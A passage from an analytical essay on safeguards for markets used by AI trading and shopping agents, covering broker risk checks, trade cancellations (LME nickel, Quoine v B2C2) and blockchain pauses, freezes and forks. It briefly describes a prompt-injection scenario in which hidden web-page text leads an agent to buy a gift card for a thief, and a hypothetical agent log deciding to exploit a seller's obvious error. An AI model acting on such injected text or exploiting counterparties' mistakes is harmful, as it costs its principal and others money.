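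The American rule has large gaps, however. It does not cover futures such as the E-mini. A broker does not have to count an order towards its threshold if it sends the order to a market maker that trades away from the exchanges, as American retail brokers do with many of their customers' orders. The rule also does not protect an agent that pays a shop by card.

In the EU, the main question is whether an agent's trading counts as algorithmic. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that it does if a computer determines the timing, price, size or any other detail of an order except where to send it, even if a person approves each order. A program that only points out an opportunity to a trader is outside the definition, unless the trader then uses an algorithm to carry out the trade. So an agent that chose a share and an amount and then waited for its principal's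 approval would still be trading algorithmically.

ESMA adds that when one party's algorithm produces an order and another party executes it, the executing party is responsible for complying with RTS 6. This suggests that a European broker would have to apply RTS 6 to orders from its customers' agents. But the briefing is not binding, and its example involves two firms, so it is unclear how far it extends to a private customer's agent.

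Testing may be the hardest duty to meet. ESMA advises firms to consider retesting an algorithm after they retrain its machine-learning components or replace an outside supplier. A broker whose customers bring their own agents may not know which model an agent uses, let alone when the model's developer last changed it. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, firms should also be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. That would be difficult for a broker that neither built nor chose the model.

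### How small orders pass the checks

The credit threshold in Rule 15c3-5 is meant to limit the broker's own losses. An agent that can spend only the money in its account poses almost no risk to the broker, so the threshold barely constrains it, but it can still lose a lot of its principal's money. For example, a fault might make an agent with $1,700, about the average in Robinhood's agent accounts, repeatedly buy and sell the same share. If each round trip costs 0.2%, the agent would lose about $310 in 100 round trips without ever exceeding its balance. The check for duplicate orders might catch this, but a broker could mistake the agent for a customer who trades often.

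Many agents acting together are harder to catch with these limits. When one broker sends orders to an exchange through another, the SEC's staff treat the sending broker as the "customer" for whom a credit threshold must be set. That threshold must be large enough for the combined orders of everyone who uses the sending broker.

Suppose the threshold is $500 million and a false news story leads 20,000 agents at the sending broker to buy $1,500 each of a small company's shares. The orders total $30 million, only 6% of the threshold, but if the shares normally trade $3 million a day, that is ten days' trading. Each order is ordinary in size, and because the orders come from different accounts, they don't look like duplicates. A price check would compare each order with the latest market price, which rises as the agents buy. The orders could all pass these checks, and the exchange's price bands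 would be the first safeguard to react. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of single orders would not have stopped them either.

Rule 15c3-5 allows for finer thresholds where appropriate, such as a separate limit for each security. The broker with access to the exchange could cap its customers' combined purchases of this company's shares at $1 million a day, a third of normal trading. This would stop the buying after fewer than 700 orders. It would also stop the buying if the news were true, and most of the agents' principals would then miss the shares only because other agents had ordered first. The cap would also be weaker if the agents used many brokers. With ten brokers, each with its own $1 million cap, the agents could buy $10 million of shares in a day, more than three days' worth of normal trading, without exceeding any broker's cap.

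## Undoing trades: US shares, London nickel and Quoine v B2C2

When a faulty order gets past a broker's checks and an exchange's price bands, the exchange may still be able to void the trades, at the expense of the other party. American stock exchanges cancel trades according to fixed thresholds. The London Metal Exchange cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades in 2022 on its chief executive's judgement, and the English courts upheld the decision. A crypto exchange in Singapore reversed 13 trades in 2017, and Singapore's courts held that it had no right to.

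### Clearly erroneous trades

American exchanges can void a trade as "clearly erroneous" if it contains an obvious error, such as a wrong price or number of shares. A party to the trade normally has 30 minutes to ask for a review. Exchange staff then compare the price with a reference price, usually that of the last sale before the disputed trading began.

In May 2010 the rules gave the exchanges a lot of discretion over which trades to cancel, and the exchanges settled on the 60% cut-off only after the crash. Under that cut-off, someone who had bought a $40 share for $17 kept it, but a purchase at $15 was cancelled. The exchanges then adopted common thresholds. In normal trading hours, a trade in a single share can be cancelled only if its price is at least 10% away from the reference price for shares trading at $25 or less, 5% for those trading at up to $50, and 3% for those above that.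 If an event affects 20 or more securities, the threshold is 30%.

Knight's router traded in 154 stocks in August 2012, so the 30% threshold applied, and exchanges cancelled trades in only six of them. Knight bore its losses on the rest. But the firms on the other side of those trades had known the rule in advance, and many had already made further trades relying on it.

A cut-off chosen afterwards can seriously harm such firms. Suppose that during a crash a market maker buys 1,000 of the $40 shares at $15 on one exchange and sells them at $20 on another, for a profit of $5,000. The exchanges then cancel trades more than 60% below the earlier price. The purchase at $15 is void, but the sale at $20 stands, so the market maker has sold 1,000 shares that it doesn't own. If the price has returned to $40, buying them costs $40,000, which turns the $5,000 profit into a $20,000 loss.

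A market maker whose purchases were cancelled after one crash has good reason not to bid in the next, when its bids would be most useful. Market makers gave the fear of cancelled trades as one reason for holding back on 24 August 2015. With a published threshold for cancellation, they can at least estimate before they trade whether a purchase will stand.

Price bands prevent most of the trades that an exchange would otherwise have to cancel. The exchanges have since changed their rules so that a trade within a working price band normally stands. However, the bands can fail. In January 2023 a backup system that staff had left running caused the New York Stock Exchange to skip the opening auctions in many shares, so trading began without a sound price on which to base the bands. In June 2024 a fault in the system that publishes the bands let shares in Berkshire Hathaway, an investment company,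 trade at a tiny fraction of their usual price. The exchange cancelled trades both times, more to correct faults in the market's own systems than to undo traders' mistakes.

### London nickel, 8 March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) is the world's main market for industrial metals. Its most actively traded nickel contract is for delivery in three months. LME Clear, a clearing house in the same group, stands between every buyer and seller and guarantees each trade, so it demands more collateral from the losing side as the price moves. The High Court's judgment in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2023) describes what happened when the nickel price moved further than anyone at the exchange had seen before.

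By early 2022 several companies held large short positions in nickel, so they would lose money if the price rose. The best known was Tsingshan, a Chinese company that uses nickel. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the price rose, and the companies had to post more collateral or buy nickel contracts to close their positions. Their buying pushed the price up further, in what traders call a short squeeze. A company that was short 10,000 tonnes would have needed another $300 million of collateral when the price went from $50,000 to $80,000 a tonne.

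The nickel price rose from about $29,000 at the close on Friday 4 March to about $50,000 at the close on Monday. Early on Tuesday it doubled, reaching $101,365 at 6:08 a.m.

The LME had price bands that should have slowed the rise. But according to the FCA, the exchange had trained its staff to treat the bands as protection against typing errors and faulty programs. When the bands began to reject trades that people meant to make, staff widened them. At 4:49 a.m. on Tuesday, with the price at $60,000, the overnight team in Hong Kong turned the bands off. Senior managers in London were available by telephone, but nobody had told the team to call them if the price kept rising. The team's routine e-mails about the price went to mailboxes that nobody read at night.

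The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, woke at about 5:30 a.m., saw the price and soon concluded that the market had become disorderly. At 7:24 a colleague circulated an estimate that members would owe another $19.75 billion in collateral by 9 a.m., and that at least five would fail to pay. The LME stopped nickel trading at 8:15. At 9 a.m. at least 25 executives met by video or telephone to decide what to do about the trades already made that day.

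They considered letting the trades stand and demanding collateral at the new prices, which could have caused several members to default. They could also have let the trades stand but calculated collateral from Monday's closing price. This would have reduced the extra collateral to $750 million, according to an estimate that arrived just before the meeting ended. But LME Clear's chief executive had already rejected the idea, because it might have left the clearing house with too little collateral if a member failed. The group also rejected repricing the trades, because the traders might never have agreed to the new prices.

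The only remaining option was to cancel trades. Nobody at the meeting could say when on Tuesday the market had become disorderly, so Chamberlain chose Monday's close as the cutoff, the last point at which he was confident the market had been orderly. The LME cancelled every nickel trade made on Tuesday, including early ones at prices not far from Monday's.

According to the FCA, the senior managers dealing with the crisis did not learn until around the next day that the price bands had been off for more than three hours. So they cancelled $12 billion of trades without knowing one reason the price had risen so fast.

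### Who gained and who lost

The cancellation helped companies with short positions and the members that had guaranteed their trades, because they no longer faced a demand for collateral based on a price of $80,000 a tonne. A company that had bought at $90,000 to close its position no longer had to pay that price, though it was short again. LME Clear avoided the risk of several defaults at once. Traders who had sold at high prices lost their profits. The investment group Elliott put its loss at about $456 million, and the trading firm Jane Street put its own at about $15 million.

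Both sued over the cancellation but did not object to the halt. They argued that the LME had listened to members who feared default but not to the sellers, and that the short squeeze was an ordinary explanation for the price rise. Their expert, a former LME manager, said that a market is orderly, however far the price moves, as long as people can enter orders, the exchange can match and publish them, and there is no sign of error or abuse.

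The judges did not accept that definition. They noted international guidance that lists large, unbalanced positions among the possible causes of disorder. They also thought that an exchange's chief executive should be able to recognise a disorderly market without expert help. This approach lets an exchange deal with events that nobody foresaw, but traders cannot work out in advance which trades will stand, whereas they can under the American thresholds.

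The claims failed in November 2023. Tobin and Desai's *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (2023) quotes Jane Street's view that traders should be able to trust that good-faith trades will be respected. Elliott appealed and lost in October 2024, according to Fountain Court's *Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of claims for nickel trading losses* (2024). City AM's *Elliott's appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024) reports the appeal judges' ruling that the law required the LME to have a power to cancel trades after an extreme price movement. The judges accepted that Elliott's agreements to sell were property. But that property had always been subject to the LME's power to cancel, so the cancellation did not infringe Elliott's rights, according to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*.

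In cases of this kind, courts judge whether a decision was lawful, which is an easier test to pass than whether it was the best available. The rulings therefore don't settle whether the LME should have let the trades stand and used Monday's price for collateral.

In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, after a 30% discount for settling. It was the regulator's first penalty against a British investment exchange. The fine was for poor controls and training before and during the crisis, not for cancelling the trades, and it did not compensate the traders who had lost their profits. The LME accepted that its nickel price had risen faster than it would have with better systems, according to Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange*.

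If the LME had kept its price bands on, it would probably have had fewer trades to cancel, and at less extreme prices. But the bands would not have ended the squeeze, because the companies with short positions would still have needed to buy. The FCA found that the largest cause of the price swings was the link between the exchange and positions held in private contracts, which the LME could not see at the time. The LME now requires weekly reports on these positions.

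### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The dispute in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020) is closer to the situation of AI agents, because no person on either side knew about the trades when they happened. Quoine ran a crypto exchange and was also its main market maker, responsible for about 98% of market-making trades. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that posted its own orders. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped posting new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine had turned off the alert that would have reported this.

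Over the next six days, other traders used up the old orders. By the night of 19 April, the order book was so thin that Quoine's software wrongly classed two customers who had borrowed ether as no longer able to cover their loans. It liquidated their positions by placing market orders to buy ether.

The best remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program also ran without human supervision. The program needed a price even when the order book was empty, so its designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The usual price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin, compared with the 12.4 or so it would have received at the usual price.

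One of the two customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the software spent about 3,000 on its behalf. Quoine had not built in one of the most basic pre-trade controls, a check that customers had enough funds to cover their trades.

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades by changing the balances in its customers' accounts. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won. Quoine's terms of use said that a filled order was "irreversible". A separate risk statement on its website said that it might cancel a trade made at an "aberrant value". That statement might have won Quoine the case, but the judges held that Quoine had not given users enough notice to make it part of the contract.

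### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's other main argument was that a mistake made the trades invalid. Courts normally enforce a bad bargain. But if a seller quotes a price per pound when he means per piece, and the buyer knows this and accepts anyway, the contract is void. Singapore courts can also set aside a contract if the buyer ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what someone knew, and on the night of 19 April nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades.

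Four of the five appeal judges focused on what the programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so its behaviour reflected his choices. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he had meant to profit from this. They counted anything he learned up to the moment of the trades, so a firm that discovers a fault and lets its program keep exploiting it would not be protected.

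Boonen passed this test. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and that he thought anyone was unlikely to trade at it. He did not know about the fault at Quoine. The majority also held that the two customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work, but had not been mistaken about the price in the relevant sense. Their orders were to buy at the best available price, and the software carried them out correctly.

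The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have allowed the trades to be set aside. He wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and thought it artificial to ask what Boonen had foreseen months earlier. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. The evidence on that was strong, because Boonen himself had e-mailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

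The majority's approach gives traders more certainty. The traders had chosen to trade through programs, without a chance to review each contract, and the majority saw no reason to give them that chance afterwards. Oddly, the approach also puts a programmer who gave little thought to how an extreme order might be filled in a stronger position than one who planned for it, although the court would still ask what the first programmer ought to have known.

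Mance's test seems to me fairer between the two sides of a trade, but harder on anyone who trades with them later. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had already used nine other exchanges to sell almost a third of the bitcoin. Mance answered that a court could refuse to undo a trade if doing so would harm an innocent third party, though nobody had argued that it would in this case.

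The majority's test is hard to apply to AI agents. An agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same request, and nobody has programmed a price into it as Boonen did. The relevant knowledge might be that of the company that trained the model, the firm that built the agent or the principal who wrote its instructions, and possibly none of them thought about the trade. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses this problem for systems that run without human involvement. The trial judge in Quoine expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

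An agent may also leave a record of its reasoning, which Boonen's program could not. Suppose an agent's log contains the line "this price must be an error, so buy before the seller notices". Under the majority's test, this might not count unless someone read the log before the trade, because no person had that thought. Under Mance's test the log would hardly matter, because that test depends on what a reasonable trader would have concluded from the price.

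### When an agent buys the wrong thing

Most mistakes by shopping agents will involve far too little money to justify going to court. A buyer can instead ask the merchant for a refund, or ask the bank that issued the card for a chargeback, which takes the payment back from the merchant under the card network's rules. The merchant can contest a chargeback, for instance with proof of delivery. Chargebacks work well when goods never arrive or a thief has used the card, but less well when the goods arrive as described and the agent misunderstood what the buyer wanted.

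Much then depends on whether the principal authorised the purchase. American federal rules limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. Actual authority covers what the cardholder allowed, and apparent authority covers what the cardholder's conduct would lead a merchant to believe was allowed.

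Suppose a customer gives an agent a card number and tells it to buy a dog toy for no more than $30. If it buys a $28 toy in the wrong size, the purchase is probably authorised, and the customer must rely on the merchant's returns policy. If it buys ten toys for $280, it has exceeded its instructions, but the merchant saw a valid card and can argue that the agent had apparent authority.

Suppose hidden text on a web page causes the agent to buy a $30 gift card and send the code to a thief. The agent has stayed within its spending limit, and the merchant has supplied a real gift card. The customer has received no benefit and would call this fraud. The bank could reply that the customer chose to give the agent the payment card.

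It is also unclear whether an agent counts as a "person" under these rules. A court might treat it as the customer's tool and hold that the customer made the purchase. The reasoning in Quoine supports that reading, since the majority held traders to what their programs did, at least within their programmed limits. A signed mandate would help settle the dispute over the ten toys, because the merchant could see the $30 limit before accepting the order. It would help less with the toy in the wrong size, unless the mandate gave the size.

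Escrow avoids some of these disputes by delaying payment. A third party holds the buyer's money and releases it once the buyer accepts the goods or a deadline passes. Delayed settlement is simpler, since the trade becomes final after a fixed time unless someone objects. Both tie up money. An agent that sells $10,000 of goods a day and waits three days for payment always has about $30,000 it can't use to buy more stock. Both also need someone to decide who is right if the buyer's agent rejects the goods and the seller's agent insists they are fine.

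### Reversing a chain of trades

Reversing a trade gets harder once the buyer has resold what it bought. Suppose agent A means to sell 100 hours of computing time at the usual price of $2.00 an hour but offers them at $0.20. Agent B buys them for $20 and resells them to agent C for $150. C uses all 100 hours before A's principal notices the error. The hours were worth $200, so A has lost $180.

If the platform voids only the first sale, A must return $20 and B must return 100 hours that no longer exist. If B instead pays their full value of $200, it loses $50 overall. Voiding both sales spares B that loss, but C then owes $200 for hours it agreed to buy for $150 and might not have bought at the higher price.

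The platform could also let C's purchase stand and make B pay its $130 profit to A. B would be no worse off than before it traded, and C would keep its bargain. A would still have lost $50. A's principal could bear that loss as the cost of the mistake, or the platform could cover it from a fund. If B had known that $0.20 was an error, there would be a case for making B pay the $50 as well.

Each of these solutions depends on arrangements that the platform must make before anything goes wrong.

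| What reversal requires | Why it matters in this example |
|---|---|
| Identity | If nobody knows who is behind B, the platform may be unable to recover the $130. |
| Records | The platform must be able to show that C used the hours that A sold, and what each agent paid. |
| A settlement delay | If B must wait an hour before reselling, A's principal may notice the error while the hours are still unused. |
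| A prior rule | B needs to know before it resells whether the platform might void a purchase at $0.20. |
| Money for compensation | Someone has to cover whatever the platform cannot recover from B. |

The LME had most of these. It could trace trades through its members, its rules allowed it to cancel them, and the nickel was not due for delivery for three months, so nobody had used it yet. The LME did not compensate the sellers, however. Quoine had the records and controlled the accounts, but it had no valid rule for cancelling the trades, and they settled without delay.

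A delay would be the most disruptive of the five for a market of fast agents, because it would hold up every honest resale to catch a few mistakes. The platform could delay only sales at unusual prices. A's offer at a tenth of the usual price would then be easy to catch, but an underpriced offer to write a custom program would not, because a custom program has no usual price.

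## Pausing contracts, halting blockchains and rewriting their history

Quoine could reverse trades because it kept its customers' accounts, but no single company keeps the accounts on a public blockchain. Validators, who run the chain's computers, check new transactions and agree to add them to the ledger in batches called blocks. Many transactions use smart contracts, which pay anyone who meets the conditions in their code. If the code has a flaw, a thief may be able to meet those conditions, and the validators will process the theft like any other payment.

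People have still stopped and undone some of these thefts. Their methods range from pausing one contract to changing a whole chain's ledger, and the broader methods affect more people who had nothing to do with the theft.

### What a thief can take under a pause, a limit and a delay

A contract with a pause function stores an on/off setting and checks it before every payment. Whoever holds the pause key can change the setting with one transaction, but that may be too late, because a thief can often empty the contract in a single transaction.

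A withdrawal limit works before anyone notices the theft. In 2023 Meir Bank and Philippe Dumonet proposed a standard version for Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts, as Blockworks' *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts* (2023) reported. Under their proposal, ERC-7265, a contract sends its outgoing payments through a second contract that adds them up. If too much leaves within a set period, the second contract either rejects further withdrawals or temporarily holds the money. Bank expected that victims could then recover most of their money, according to The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks*, though he was promoting his own proposal.

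A time delay makes a withdrawal, or a change to the contract's code, wait before it takes effect, so that someone can cancel it.

The table shows how much a thief could take from a contract holding $100 million. The withdrawal limit is an example from *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026). Up to $1 million can leave at once, and the allowance refills at $1 million a day.

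| Safeguard | Loss if someone stops the contract after 1 hour | Loss if someone stops it after 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only, flaw lets out everything at once | $100 million | $100 million |
| Pause only, flaw lets out $1 million a minute | $60 million | $100 million |
| Withdrawal limit and pause | $1.04 million | $4 million |
| 48-hour delay on withdrawals and a way to cancel them | Nothing | $100 million |

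A limit caps the loss at the starting allowance plus whatever refills before someone stops the contract. The delay leads to a smaller loss than the limit if someone is watching, but a much larger one if nobody is.

Both also slow down honest customers. Under this limit, someone with $5 million in the contract would need four days to withdraw it, even if nobody else withdrew anything. Worried depositors would use up the day's allowance almost at once, so each would have a reason to withdraw first, much like the magnet effect before a trading halt.

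Ahmadvand and colleagues tested these controls in a model of past thefts from bridges, the systems that move tokens from one blockchain to another. They collected 72 incidents with losses of $3.52 billion. With the limit from the table and a stop after one hour, the modeled losses fell to $123 million. For their headline figure, a 105-fold cut to $33 million, they also assumed that the bridges had fixed the weaknesses the thieves used.

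However, few large bridges could operate with a limit that tight. The Ronin bridge lost $625 million in 2022, and its operators took six days to notice, according to Elem and Talmon's *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026). With a limit of $1 million a day, Ronin's customers would have needed about 20 months to withdraw the same sum. Ahmadvand and colleagues give their top rating to daily limits of up to 5% of a bridge's holdings. For $625 million, that is about $31 million a day, so a thief could have taken almost $190 million in those six days, leaving about 70% of the money in the bridge.

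A limit also has to cover every way a thief can take money through the contract. In nine of the thefts in the model, the thief used permissions that customers had given the contract to spend from their accounts, and didn't touch the contract's own deposits.

Delays matter most for changes to the contract itself. Ahmadvand and colleagues had timing data for seven thefts in which the thief first changed a bridge's code or controls, for instance by naming a new owner. In four of them the money left within an hour, once after only 24 seconds. A 48-hour delay on such changes doesn't inconvenience ordinary customers, because they never make them. But it also delays urgent repairs, so the bridge also needs a pause function that works immediately.

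### Circuit breakers built into tokens

Pausing one contract does not stop a token from trading elsewhere. In *Mitigating Flash Crashes in DeFi* (decentralised finance, or financial services run by smart contracts), Vander Vos proposes putting the circuit breaker in the token's own contract. When the price falls too far, the contract would reject all transfers of the token for five minutes, and messages to other blockchains would halt transfers there too. Vander Vos works at Circle, which issues a widely used dollar token.

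The contract needs a way to get the price. Checking it before every transfer would make each transfer slower and more expensive. Checking it at intervals could miss a crash between two checks. An outside service could trigger the halt instead, but an attacker might take over that service.

Trading could continue on company-run exchanges during such a halt, despite Vander Vos's claim that nobody could bypass it. When two customers of one of these exchanges trade a token, the exchange usually just changes its own records, without a transfer on the blockchain. The halt could also hurt borrowers, who could not use the token to repay a loan or add collateral during those five minutes. The proposal has no test results, so it is hard to say how serious these problems would be.

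*ASAS-BridgeAMM* (2026) describes a gentler design for an exchange attached to a bridge. When messages between the two blockchains slow down, the exchange tightens its withdrawal limits and counts bridged tokens at a larger discount, then relaxes both once conditions return to normal. In a replay of 547 days of past data, the design cut the worst shortfall from a bridge failure by 73%. However, the traders in a replay cannot react to tighter limits, and real traders might leave earlier.

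### How often emergency powers came in time

The early record of pause functions was poor. *SoK* (2022), a study of attacks on decentralised finance by Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, found that 87 of 183 victims had a pause function. Only 51 of those 87 used it within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour.

Elem and Talmon looked at 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that emergency powers could have helped in 601. People used such powers in 130 of those 601 cases, or about 22%. Elem and Talmon could check the details of 52 of the 130. When a few keyholders could act on their own, the median response took about 30 minutes. Councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks.

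These figures look much better than those from 2022, but the two studies are hard to compare. Elem and Talmon measure time from when someone detects the attack, which at Ronin was six days after the theft. They also chose the 52 cases for the quality of their records, and well-run projects probably keep better records.

Elem and Talmon also give each response a success rate, which seems to be the percentage of the money at risk that it saved. Responses that stopped a whole application or blockchain had an average rate of about 40% but a median of only 10%. A typical halt came after most of the money had gone, and a few very successful ones raised the average. Responses aimed at single accounts or functions did slightly better on average, so the wider halts caused more disruption without saving more money.

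Votes had the highest average, 88%, but there were only five, and most decided what to do with money that was already frozen. They are weak evidence of how well a vote would stop a theft in progress.

### Freezing a thief's account

Validators can leave a blockchain running and refuse to process transactions from certain addresses. On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Within hours, Sui's validators began refusing transactions from two addresses that held $162 million of it. The thief had already moved the rest to another blockchain.

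The freeze stopped the money from moving but did not return it to Cetus, because only the thief had the keys. Validators therefore voted on a software change that would move the money without the thief's signature. According to Elem and Talmon, holders of 90.9% of the stake, the tokens that determine a validator's voting power, voted in favour. The Sui Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, abstained. The money went to an account controlled jointly by Cetus, the foundation and a security firm, with four of six signatures needed to move it.

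A freeze can also fail by leaving open another way to move the money. In November 2025 a thief exploited a flaw in Balancer, an exchange that ran on several blockchains, and took more than $100 million across them. On one of the blockchains, Sonic, the developers froze the suspected addresses within two hours. But the thief had signed a permission that let a different address collect the tokens, and the freeze did not block it. Elem and Talmon report that 78.5% of the money on Sonic was lost this way. AI agents may use similar permissions to spend from their principals' accounts, so a platform that froze a faulty agent would also have to cancel its permissions.

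### KelpDAO and the 30,766 ether

On 18 April 2026 a thief took 116,500 rsETH tokens, worth about $292 million, from a bridge used by KelpDAO. The bridge released tokens as soon as one outside verifier approved a message from another blockchain, and the thief fed that verifier false data. The code worked as written, so auditing it would not have found the problem, but anyone could have seen on the blockchain that the bridge relied on a single verifier.

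AI agents may make such weaknesses easier to find, and thieves can use such agents as easily as bridge operators can. Ahmadvand and colleagues gave an agent the contract addresses of eight hacked bridges and blockchain data from before each attack. It identified the weakness used in each attack. Its training data may have included reports of some of the thefts, so the test does not show how well it would do on a bridge that nobody has attacked.

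The thief then used some of the stolen rsETH as collateral to borrow other tokens. *Bottlenecked* (Chitra, Schneider and Thogiti, 2026) puts the release from the bridge at 17:35 UTC and the first freezes by lenders at around 19:00. In those 85 minutes or so, the borrowing moved much of the loss to lenders that had nothing to do with the bridge. The largest, Aave, was left with up to $230 million of bad debt, according to The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*.

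Chitra and colleagues look for ways to limit this damage without relying on a quick freeze. In one of their examples, seven pools of money lend against seven kinds of collateral and must be able to lend three units in total. If each kind of collateral has its own pool, a failure can drain only one unit, but the pools must hold seven units and a reserve of one, for a total of eight. If every kind can back loans from every pool, the pools need only three units, but a single failure can drain all three, so the reserve must also be three, for a total of six. If each kind can back loans from three of the pools, 3.5 units and a reserve of 1.5 are enough, for a total of five. In tests based on real lending markets, the savings were often smaller.

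Some of the thief's money was on Arbitrum, a blockchain that processes transactions separately and records the results on Ethereum. Any nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's Security Council can change the blockchain's core contracts immediately. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council used this power to move 30,766 ether out of the thief's account. In one step, it replaced the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could send a transaction in someone else's name, used that version to make the transfer, and put the old contract back.

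The frozen ether was worth about $71 million, nearly a quarter of what the thief had taken. The freeze came 58 or 82 hours after the theft (published accounts disagree about the date), far too late to prevent the borrowing. It worked only because the thief had not moved the ether.

The council sent the ether to an address from which only a vote by holders of Arbitrum's token could release it. The holders supported giving it to a fund for the theft's victims. But on 1 May a law firm served a restraining notice on Arbitrum on behalf of people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea and Iran over terrorism. The firm cited public claims that North Korean hackers had stolen the ether, and argued that if they had, it could be used to pay North Korea's debts.

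*Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets*, by yyctrader, reports that Aave's software company asked a federal court in New York to lift the notice or make the creditors post a bond of at least $300 million. Later in May the court allowed the token holders to vote on moving the ether to Aave. The case continued, however, so the victims could not yet count on keeping the money.

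The dispute shows that emergency powers can attract legal demands. While the thief held the ether, the creditors had nobody to serve with an order. Once the council had shown that it could take money from any account, creditors and governments had a reason to ask it to do so.

Several members of Arbitrum's forum supported the freeze but asked when the council would use the power again, since it had published no criteria. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that about six months later, on 30 October 2026, the council used the same method to take 8,425 ether and 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens from an address linked to a theft from the exchange Binance. Basis Desk labels its articles as AI-generated, but Brooks's *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026) also reports the freeze.

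The frozen money was a tiny part of the whole theft, which Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) puts at $6.3 billion. The article reported on 1 December that a court in Abu Dhabi had given holders of stolen assets six weeks to hand them over. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported that token holders were voting on whether to release Arbitrum's portion to Binance. The vote had reached its quorum of 150 million tokens, with 160.6 million in favour.

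### Halting a whole blockchain

If a blockchain's validators stop producing blocks, no transactions can go through. BNB Chain is a blockchain closely linked to Binance. On 6 October 2022 a thief fraudulently withdrew two million of its tokens, worth about $570 million, from its bridge. The blockchain's operators contacted its 26 active validators one by one, and the validators halted it within hours.

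By then about $100 million had moved to other blockchains, according to the operators' first estimate. The thief could not move the rest because the new software that validators installed before restarting contained a list of blocked addresses. By value, this was one of the most successful interventions on any blockchain, mostly because the thief could not sell or move so many tokens quickly.

Nobody else on BNB Chain could transact either. A borrower whose collateral was losing value could not add more, and a trader with offsetting positions on two blockchains could close only one of them. The price of BNB Chain's token kept moving on ordinary exchanges, so some loans may no longer have had enough collateral when the chain restarted.

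The validators of Berachain, a smaller blockchain, halted it during the Balancer theft in November 2025, when about $12 million was at risk. They then installed a fork to recover the money. The money was held by a trading bot operator who claimed to have taken it to protect it, and who returned it when the blockchain restarted about a day later. The halt probably helped by preventing the operator from spending the money, but the return was voluntary, so the case is weak evidence that the fork alone would have worked.

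After a halt, validators could also roll the blockchain back to a point before the theft. This is much more disruptive because it also erases honest transactions. If a customer had moved $10,000 from the halted blockchain to another one an hour after the theft, a rollback would put the $10,000 back in the customer's old account but leave the copy on the other blockchain. The customer would then have $20,000, and the bridge would bear the loss.

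The developers of the Flow blockchain proposed a rollback after a theft of about $3.9 million in December 2025, then dropped it when companies that ran bridges and other services objected. Instead, they restricted 1,060 accounts, less than 0.01% of the total, and destroyed the counterfeit tokens the thief had created.

### The DAO and the Ethereum fork of 2016

The best-known reversal on a blockchain, and one of the first, followed a theft from The DAO, an investment fund with no managers that was run by a contract on Ethereum. The fund raised ether worth about $150 million in the spring of 2016. Its contract paid out each withdrawal before updating the investor's balance. On 17 June a thief used this flaw to withdraw the same money repeatedly, making each new request before the update, and took about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million.

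The DAO's rules happened to include a long delay. Investors left by moving their ether into a new fund with the same code, and nobody could withdraw money from a new fund for at least 27 days. The thief had used this exit, so nobody could spend the stolen ether during the delay, and it stayed in a publicly visible contract.

The delay gave people time to decide. It also kept the thief from selling the ether to thousands of innocent buyers, which would have made a reversal much harder.

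At the time, miners did the work on Ethereum that validators do now. The first plan was for miners to ignore transactions that moved the stolen ether, much as Sui's validators did nine years later. The developers abandoned this plan after researchers found that attackers could have used the rule to clog the network. They then wrote a fork that would move the ether from The DAO and its offshoots to a new contract, from which investors could withdraw their money.

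There was no formal procedure for approving the fork. In an online poll weighted by ether held, 87% of the votes were in favour, but they represented only about 5% of all ether. The miners, exchanges and others who ran Ethereum's software decided by installing the new version or keeping the old one. Most installed the new one, and the fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. It changed balances in the ledger but erased no blocks, so strictly speaking it did not rewrite the ledger's history, and everyone else's payments stood.

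A minority kept running the old software. They argued that The DAO's contract had run exactly as written, and The DAO's own terms gave the code precedence over any description of it. They also thought that making an exception for one large fund would lead to requests for others. Their blockchain, now called Ethereum Classic, shares all of Ethereum's history up to the fork. Everyone who held ether at that moment then had the same number of coins on each blockchain, and the thief kept the stolen coins on Ethereum Classic.

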